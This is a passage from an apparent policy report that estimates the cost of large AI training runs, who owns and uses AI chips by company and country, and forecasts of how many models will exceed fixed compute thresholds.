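| 5 × 10²⁶ (running example) | 347 million | 145,000 | $690 million | $1.02 billion |

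Two dollars an hour was a common assumption until recently, but rents have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The table's higher price, $2.95 for an H100 in late November 2026, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind this figure, but it is close to the $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53.

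The cost also depends on the chip. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, which helps mainly with running models. It rented for $6.88 an hour in late November, so an actor who could get only H200s would pay about $2.4 billion for the running example.

Utilisation is the other large uncertainty. With Denain and Wu's ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price, the running example costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion. That range is much narrower than the uncertainty about the threshold itself.

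A small actor can also try to spend less by using fewer chips for longer. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates two years for the same number of chips because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which makes each chip two and a half times as productive.

Nobody would sensibly start a five-year run, however. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run with a simple model of opportunity costs, in which a developer who waits can start with better algorithms and cheaper chips. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, as in the older estimate. If the owner of the sixteen chips waits *w* years before starting, the total time until the model is ready is

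w + 5 / 3<sup>w</sup>

This total is smallest when *w* is about a year and a half. The run then takes eleven months, so the owner has the model after two and a half years instead of five. The sixteen chips still can't produce it quickly, but a patient actor is less limited than the simple division implies.

### Checking the formula against real runs

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its model V3 in December 2024 and published the cost of the training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an Allen Institute for AI model, cites that cost as $5.576 million in H800-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and links. At $2 an hour, $5.576 million buys 2.79 million chip-hours. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, converts to 2.78 million chip-hours.

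The match is partly luck. The published cost excludes R1's additional training, which the FLOP estimate includes. DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits and reached only about 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak speed. The formula assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, which happens to give the same speed.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides a cleaner test of the formula. Its 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 500 billion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula gives 6,250 chip-hours on chips of the H100's generation, and the paper reports about 6,300. However, the run was more than a hundred times smaller than the lowest row of the table, and large clusters are harder to keep fully in use.

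The formula fits OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b less well. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which the formula converts to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ would require an implausible 66% utilisation at 16 bits or a plausible 33% at 8 bits. The model card gives no FLOP figure to check either estimate against, and Scher and colleagues may have derived theirs from the chip-hours.

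*EngGPT2* (2026) shows how a less experienced developer might fare. Its pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 235,000 hours on A100s, the chips that preceded the H100. Utilisation was 21%, and it fell to 14% and 8% in later stages. The developers calculated their total of 5.5 × 10²² FLOP from the hours with this same formula, so these figures are not an independent check on the formula. At 40% utilisation, pre-training would have taken only about 123,000 hours. The costs in the table would roughly double for a developer with similar utilisation to *EngGPT2*'s.

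All of these runs are far below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula seems accurate to within a factor of about two for runs of a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. Extending it to the running example assumes that an actor can keep 145,000 chips as busy as a few thousand.

### Experiments and failed runs

The formula prices only the run that produces the finished model. Before it, developers test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs' share of everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development:

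| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total spending as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, which is too low because the denominator still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

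If these multiples held for the running example, the $1.02 billion run would be part of a programme costing $4.5 billion to $10.7 billion. At least one developer spends on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The filing doesn't show how much of that went into final runs.

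Denain and Wu suggest that a newcomer doesn't have to pay for the whole programme. Followers can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. They should therefore need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, because it devotes about the same share to final runs as OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide the question.

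These companies also do research for future products, while an actor who wants one dangerous model can stop after building it. A narrower project gives some idea of the minimum development overhead. *It's All Training* (2026) describes producing a body of synthetic text for training small models, and counts every job on the project's cluster. The final production took 6,145 of 16,044 H100-hours, so even with a single well-defined goal, the whole project used 2.6 times as much compute as the final production alone.

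A skilled team can avoid failure on a large training run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can force a team to go back to an earlier version of the model. A newcomer who needed two full attempts would pay twice the price in the table, not counting experiments.

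A factor of two to ten seems reasonable for a follower's total compute, and someone who copies a published method closely would be near the lower end. In the running example, the total would cost roughly $2 billion to $10 billion.

### Post-training

Some published training figures cover only pre-training, and the share that post-training adds varies widely. In *EngGPT2*, post-training took about 4,000 hours, less than 2% of the total. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model built by continuing the pre-training of an existing one. Fine-tuning it on worked examples took about a third of the 53,000 hours listed, which exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

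The threshold here includes post-training, but some of that work costs more per FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The chips spend much of their time generating text, which they do inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the simulation in their appendix, so the number is uncertain. If a fifth of the running example's FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, total chip-hours would rise by 60%.

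*Olmo 3* avoids some of these gaps by reporting elapsed time. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a dedicated cluster of 1,024 H100s. That comes to $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. The figure includes post-training, repeated evaluations and idle time between stages, but not the research before training began.

### Staff and data

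Salaries matter most for small runs. If we assume a team of twenty engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, salaries add $6 million a year. That is three times the rent for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30% of the rent for 10²⁵, and less than 1% for the running example, although a run of that size would need a far larger team. An actor who can afford the chips for a small run may therefore be unable to afford the engineers.

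Data can be almost free or prohibitively expensive. At $2.95 an hour, all the chip time in *It's All Training* would cost less than $50,000, which is little for a complete body of training text. The team also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write examples for its data-generating models, so it benefited from training that Google had paid for. Specialised laboratory data can cost much more, because somebody may have to do the experiments first.

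### Renting and buying

Multiplying chip-hours by a price gives the actual cost only if an actor can rent exactly the hours it needs, which wasn't the case in March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that providers had sold out of short-term capacity and that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find. Most large providers preferred contracts of at least a year.

An actor who wanted to finish the running example in 100 days but had to rent the 145,000 chips for a year would pay about $3 billion at the March price of $2.35 per chip-hour, instead of $820 million for 100 days. It could avoid the extra cost by renting 40,000 chips and training for the whole year.

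Rent normally covers the server and the network, but a buyer pays for them separately. This is why Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes other server hardware, switches and cables in the cost of acquiring a cluster. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's price guide, puts the card alone at $25,000 to $35,000. At that price, the 145,000 cards for the running example would cost $3.6 billion to $5.1 billion, around four times the rent for the run.

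The buyer still owns the chips afterwards, and they have recently held their value well. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents rose 35% in 2026. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, 100 days of use costs about $200 million, plus electricity and the rest of the data centre. So an actor who already owns a cluster can do the run for much less than the market rent, but one who must buy a cluster first needs several billion dollars up front.

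Export controls raise the price further for some buyers. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an offer in China of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server. At rents of up to 85,000 yuan a month, buying would take more than three years to pay off, though SMM cautions that the offer is a single quote. The markup is larger for newer chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, nearly five times as much.

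## Counting who can obtain that much compute today

To finish a training run in 100 days, an actor needs about 290 H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP, 2,900 for 10²⁵ and 145,000 for the running example of 5 × 10²⁶. An estimator can look for such actors among chip owners, the developers who use the chips, or organisations that have already trained models this large. These three methods identify different actors and produce very different counts.

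### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself.

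There is no public register of AI chips, so these figures are based on financial data. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and its competitors have sold, mainly from their revenue and the average price of a chip, and then divides the sales among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys.

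Epoch AI adjusts analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue where they look wrong. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen even though Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%. Epoch AI also accounts for discounts to big buyers. If these buyers make up half the market and pay 5% to 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys 3% to 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

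The result is approximate. Epoch AI tracks five chip designers, and most of its 90% intervals for sales span a factor of about two. Its total includes chips that owners have retired and chips not yet installed in a data centre. Allowing for the delay before installation, between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025.

The 29% that the five companies don't own comes to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the price table, those chips could complete the following numbers of runs in 100 days:

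| Training compute (FLOP) | Runs if every chip sold is working | Runs if 12 to 16 million of the 20 million are working |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 20,000 | 12,000 to 16,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 1,200 to 1,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 | 24 to 32 |

The number of actors is much smaller than the number of runs, because some owners are very large. Chinese companies together have a little over a million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has about 852,000. xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI in newer data) has about 550,000, and Tesla reports 120,000 for training. That leaves roughly 3 million, which nobody has fully broken down by owner. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of them.

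Few of those smaller companies can have 145,000 chips. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the US and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 together own fewer than 852,000 H100-equivalents, so at most five of them could have enough for the running example. CoreWeave has an interest in the comparison, but Epoch AI briefly looked at its main rivals and also found none close to it in size.

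According to the ownership data, seven US actors have enough chips for the running example: the five giants, CoreWeave and xAI. Tesla has slightly too few, but it could finish the same run in four months.

These totals are quickly going out of date. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone to equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That equals a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

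### Which countries have them

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary with the method used, while estimates of the US share are about the same. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that customs records suggest about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the US. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites another Epoch AI analysis, of known computing clusters, that puts China's share at 14% to 15%.

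The figures measure different things. A company can own chips in another country, and the accuracy of a list of clusters depends on what their owners disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats public data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

The 5% also leaves out chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a lower estimate of 452,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

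The ranges are this wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The 20 million already includes the smuggled chips, since somebody bought them from the manufacturer, so counting them moves compute from unlisted owners to China without changing the total. With the median estimate, China's share rises to about 9%, close to the figure from customs records, although the periods don't match exactly.

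This brings China's total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most a dozen owners with 145,000 each. The real number of such owners is surely lower. Smuggling may matter more at smaller thresholds, because one seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, about what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs.

China's own chips could also support a large run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest site. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 98,000, which in theory is enough to finish the running example in five months.

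Compute is much scarcer outside these two countries. Mreža's 2025 Croatian article *Globalna AI računalna središta* reports an Oxford University count in which 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI, and only 24 had the kind of compute needed to train an advanced model. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites a later Oxford report that found 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies.

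Governments elsewhere are trying to change this. Nvidia got 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from projects it calls "sovereign AI", which are meant to increase the AI capabilities or independence of countries other than the US. Epoch AI's figures for Oracle imply that Nvidia sold nearly 7 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, so 15% would be about a million. Split evenly among twenty countries, that would be about 50,000 each. But "sovereign AI" has no clear definition, and companies own most of these projects even when a government promotes them.

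### Who uses the chips

Two of the three developers with the most compute own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column names the companies that own most of the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
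| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips using Nvidia's specifications and an assumed mix of chip models. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 lead to a similar figure. Spread over a fleet that more than quadrupled during the year, that spending comes to roughly $1.70 to $2 per H100-equivalent an hour, about what chips rented for at the time.

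The estimates for Google and Meta are much less certain. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with other systems, such as those that choose advertisements. Meta also uses many of its chips to recommend posts. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents therefore gave its AI developers no clear lead over OpenAI.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the compute that was running. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and other uses such as video generation, biology and robotics. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only US developers, so the list omits the leading Chinese ones.

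An actor can gain or lose a large amount of compute through a rental agreement. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. With Colossus 1 alone, Anthropic could complete the running example in about seven weeks.

Sometimes it isn't obvious whose compute it is. Microsoft uses some chips to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and counting those chips as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. An actor is whoever decides how to use the compute, so the chips should count as Microsoft's.

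Developers also can't use all of their compute for training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to serve customers. Half of its fleet would still be enough for six simultaneous runs the size of the running example.

The data on compute use add OpenAI and Anthropic to the seven US owners, for a total of nine companies. Google and DeepMind count as one actor here, as do Meta and its lab, because each parent company can reallocate the chips.

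### Renting

Actors who appear in neither list can still obtain compute by renting it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. If these chips are only as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in eight days and the running example in a little over thirteen months. The ownership data assign rented compute to the cloud company, so none of these chips count towards ByteDance or China.

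This arrangement is legal. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, subject to restrictions on use and screening against sanctions lists. Screening stops listed companies and people, but it doesn't by itself show what an unlisted customer intends to train. A provider that sees only how busy the chips are may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a chatbot or a more dangerous model.

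An actor that wants to stay unnoticed can rent enough compute for a small run much more easily than for a large one, provided some cloud company has chips to spare. The running example would take up 17% of CoreWeave's chips for 100 days, and no cloud company would commit that much hardware without knowing a good deal about the customer. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 0.03% of those chips over the same period.

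Renting also means that N, the number of actors able to reach the threshold, can exceed the number who could reach it at the same time. Suppose a provider has 3,000 spare chips, and a hundred companies could each afford to rent all of them for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. All hundred belong in N, but there are only enough chips for one of them to do the run at a time. The compute that actors *could* obtain can therefore add up to far more than the world has.

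### Who has already trained such models

A developer that has trained a model above a compute threshold has shown that it could obtain that much compute. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) developed 19 of them.

The 33 models come from 12 organisations. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Three are Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. The other two are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco.

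The list could easily be wrong by a few names. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco all have estimates between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁵, so slightly lower estimates would take them off it. When a developer publishes too little to calculate its training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list, but the evidence was too weak to include them.

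The same list has only two organisations above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI and Anthropic, both American. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed that level. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training run, on which the running example is based, was still the largest of known size when Epoch AI described its data in September 2026, so xAI is the only organisation known to have done a run that large.

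More than one organisation could obtain that much compute. The record gives a minimum, because it covers only what organisations have chosen to do and to reveal. OpenAI used almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but it doesn't publish the size of its training runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own far more chips than most of the 12 organisations on the 10²⁵ list, but none of them is on it. DeepSeek isn't on it either, because it trained its well-known models with about 4 × 10²⁴.

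The record is even less useful at 10²³ FLOP, the level above which Epoch AI calls a model large-scale. Epoch AI found two models above that level in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023, but it did not count the organisations behind them. If these developers had released as many models each, on average, as those on the later 10²⁵ list, the 40 would have come from about 15 developers. A training run of this size now needs only 29 H100s for 100 days. Renting them would cost $140,000 to $200,000, so many organisations could do such a run without announcing a model.

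The concentration of compute by country is clearer than any of these counts. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the US and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026.

### What each type of actor could command

The table combines these sources into rough ranges for six types of actor, assuming that each actor uses all its chips for one 100-day run.

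| Actor | H100-equivalents | Largest run (FLOP) | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major states (US, China) | 100,000 to 3 million | 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | Chips in the country | How many the government could buy, rent or take over |
| Other states | 1,000 to 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Nvidia's revenue from national projects | Each country's share, and the government's control over it |
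| Large firms | 10,000 to 5 million | 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁸ | Chips owned or used by the nine US companies and Tesla | All other firms |
| Start-ups and universities | 100 to 10,000 | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁵ | A few published training runs | The range as a whole |
| Criminal groups | 10 to 1,000 | 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ | Nothing | Everything |
| Individuals | 1 to 20 | 3 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² | Rental prices | What a person would spend |

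The figures for major states depend mostly on politics. Both governments have jurisdiction over companies with far more chips than the governments would need, but the ownership data don't show how quickly a government could take control of those chips or whether the companies would cooperate. For the other states, the top of the range assumes that a government controls a whole national project. Many states have no data centres suited to AI and would have to rent compute.

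Organisations far smaller than Google have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, as Arcee did with Trinity Large. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more. At $2.95 an hour each, 10,000 H100s cost about $71 million for 100 days, so a start-up that had raised $100 million would have to spend most of it on a single run to reach the top of the range. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups but now belong with the large firms.

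There is no evidence on how much compute criminal groups have, so the range for them is a budget of $70,000 to $7 million converted into chips. Some groups certainly have more money than that, but they would have to pass a provider's checks or buy hardware, and then find people able to train a large model. An individual can rent one H100 for 100 days for $7,000, or twenty for the same period for $140,000. Home computers are useful for running existing models, but they add little to what a person could train.

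People can also pool their hardware over the internet. In principle, 290 people with one H100 each could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, though it would actually take longer because home connections move data between chips far more slowly than the links inside a data centre. A successful pool would count as one actor, since no single member can decide what the group trains.

### A count for each threshold

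In the running example, the nine US companies could obtain enough compute. Chinese companies add between one and a dozen actors, smaller clouds add at most about five, and the US and Chinese governments add two, so a reasonable range is 10 to 30. Second Thoughts gives a lower figure, arguing that only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs. But that figure counts companies that have made the investment, and some of the others own enough chips to train such a model if they chose.

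The number of actors that could afford a 10²⁵ FLOP run depends on how much experimentation they need. The run itself costs $14 million to $20 million. If the whole project costs twice that, most of the start-ups that have raised $100 million could afford it, which puts the count in the hundreds. If the project costs ten times as much as the run, as it did at OpenAI, the total is $140 million to $200 million and many of those start-ups could not afford it. In either case, the record of 12 organisations is too low because it omits companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

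Any company, university or government agency with a few million dollars to spare could obtain 10²⁴ FLOP by renting 290 H100s, if a provider had them available. That suggests thousands of actors, and quite possibly tens of thousands, although nobody has counted them.

In the running example, if the whole project, including experiments, needs two to ten times the compute of the final run, an owner of 145,000 H100s would take between seven months and almost three years to finish it. Google could do it in weeks. Some of the 10 to 30 actors would therefore need much longer than others to build such a model, even though all of them have enough chips.

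## Projecting the count above a fixed threshold

About 10 to 30 actors could obtain enough compute for the running example today. That number will rise even if training algorithms never improve, because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Keeping the threshold fixed shows how much of the rise comes from these two causes alone. Researchers have made two detailed projections of this kind, but both count published AI models above a threshold, so estimating the number of actors takes a further step.

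### Growth in chips and spending

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per inflation-adjusted dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. But it barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

At that rate, an actor with a constant budget needs almost six years to afford a training run ten times larger. A start-up that can just afford 10²⁵ FLOP today would need nearly ten years to afford the running example, which is 50 times larger. For anyone renting H100s, the same budget has recently bought less compute, because rental prices rose by about a third in 2026.

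Leading developers' compute grows much faster because they also spend more each year. Their training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the compute they use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six in Epoch AI's data. A start-up whose compute grew that quickly would close the fiftyfold gap in about two and a half years. So the number of actors above a fixed threshold depends more on who can raise money than on how fast chips improve.

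Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, begin to count. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months over a similar period, more than tripling each year, so the biggest sites are growing faster than the supply as a whole.

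Money could also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

### Dividing up the world's compute

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast to the end of 2028. They estimate how much compute the world will use for AI, how much of that will go into training, and how developers will divide the training compute between large and small models.

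Kumar and Manning combine two estimates of how fast the total grows. Compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario is 3.4-fold a year. Dean expects the number of chips to grow 1.35-fold a year, their efficiency 1.65-fold, and the share of this capacity that people use for AI 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight as Epoch's, which produces 4.1-fold growth a year. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

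They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models and other uses.

The division between large and small models follows a simple rule:

A(m) = m<sup>k</sup>

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The parameter k describes how strongly developers concentrate compute in big models. In the data from 2017 to 2023, k was between about 0.9 and 1.1, so Kumar and Manning draw it at random from that range.

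If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90% of the compute, those in the next tenfold band get 9%, and those in the band below that get 0.9%. Each band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above, but its models are a tenth of the size, so every band contains the same number of models. If k is lower, small models get a larger share of the compute and there are more of them. When k is 0.5, for example, the top band gets only 68%.

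The forecast also needs the size of the largest run, which it sets as a share, *s*, of the year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute recorded for 2020. The largest models of 2022 and 2024, Minerva and GPT-4o, used about 15% and 10%. Kumar and Manning draw *s* from between 5% and 50%, favouring lower values for future years because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale. In their worked example, each tenfold band has room for about 56 models if *s* is 5%, but only about five if it is 50%.

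With k equal to 1, these assumptions imply an approximate formula:

new models per year above the threshold ≈ ln(M / R) / s

M is the training compute of the largest run and R is the threshold. If M grows about fourfold a year and *s* is about 16%, the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, then each year adds about nine more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's median estimates roughly follow this pattern, with 22, 32, 40 and 48 models added above 10²⁵ FLOP in the four years from 2025. The total therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially.

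The forecast gives these cumulative numbers of models, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10²⁸ | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

Interpolating between the rows for 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ gives about 40 models above the running example's 5 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

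Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. By the end of 2023, for instance, there were 19 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, against a predicted median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast's intervals will hold. That seems too strong, because they fitted the method's allocation rule to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and some of the intervals are very wide. The result for 2024 is slightly better evidence because they left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of the largest run to match GPT-4o.

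Other reasonable assumptions mostly raise the forecast. Giving the two growth rates equal weight raises the median 2028 count above 10²⁵ from 165 to 195. Using training shares of 70% to 90%, from Epoch AI's GATE model, raises it to 221. (The paper repeats the GATE numbers for a small reduction in k, apparently by mistake.) A large reduction in k, to between 0.5 and 0.7, raises the median count above 10²⁵ to 359 but the median count above 10²⁶ only to 113. k matters most far below the largest runs, so it affects the lower threshold more, and it will matter again once the compute requirement starts to fall.

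### Starting from the largest run

A month later, Epoch AI published a projection to 2030 that works in the opposite direction, starting with the largest training run. It uses six inputs. Three determine that run's size: the cost of the hardware, the computation each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Two more are the number of notable models released each year and the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The last is the spread of model sizes since 2010, which Epoch AI reshapes to fit the chosen number of models near the top. Epoch AI then draws models at random from this spread and counts those above the threshold.

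A model is notable if it advances the state of the art, collects more than 1,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, costs more than a million dollars to train or has clear historical importance. Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to make three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
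| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues existing trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors, spending levels off, and only one or two developers keep up. The aggressive scenario needs up to $13 trillion of hardware and about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone in 2030, as much power as the highest forecast Epoch AI found for all AI. Epoch AI had halved the investment in this scenario because the original version needed even more power. It calls the reduced version plausible but unlikely, so 528 is better treated as an upper bound than a forecast.

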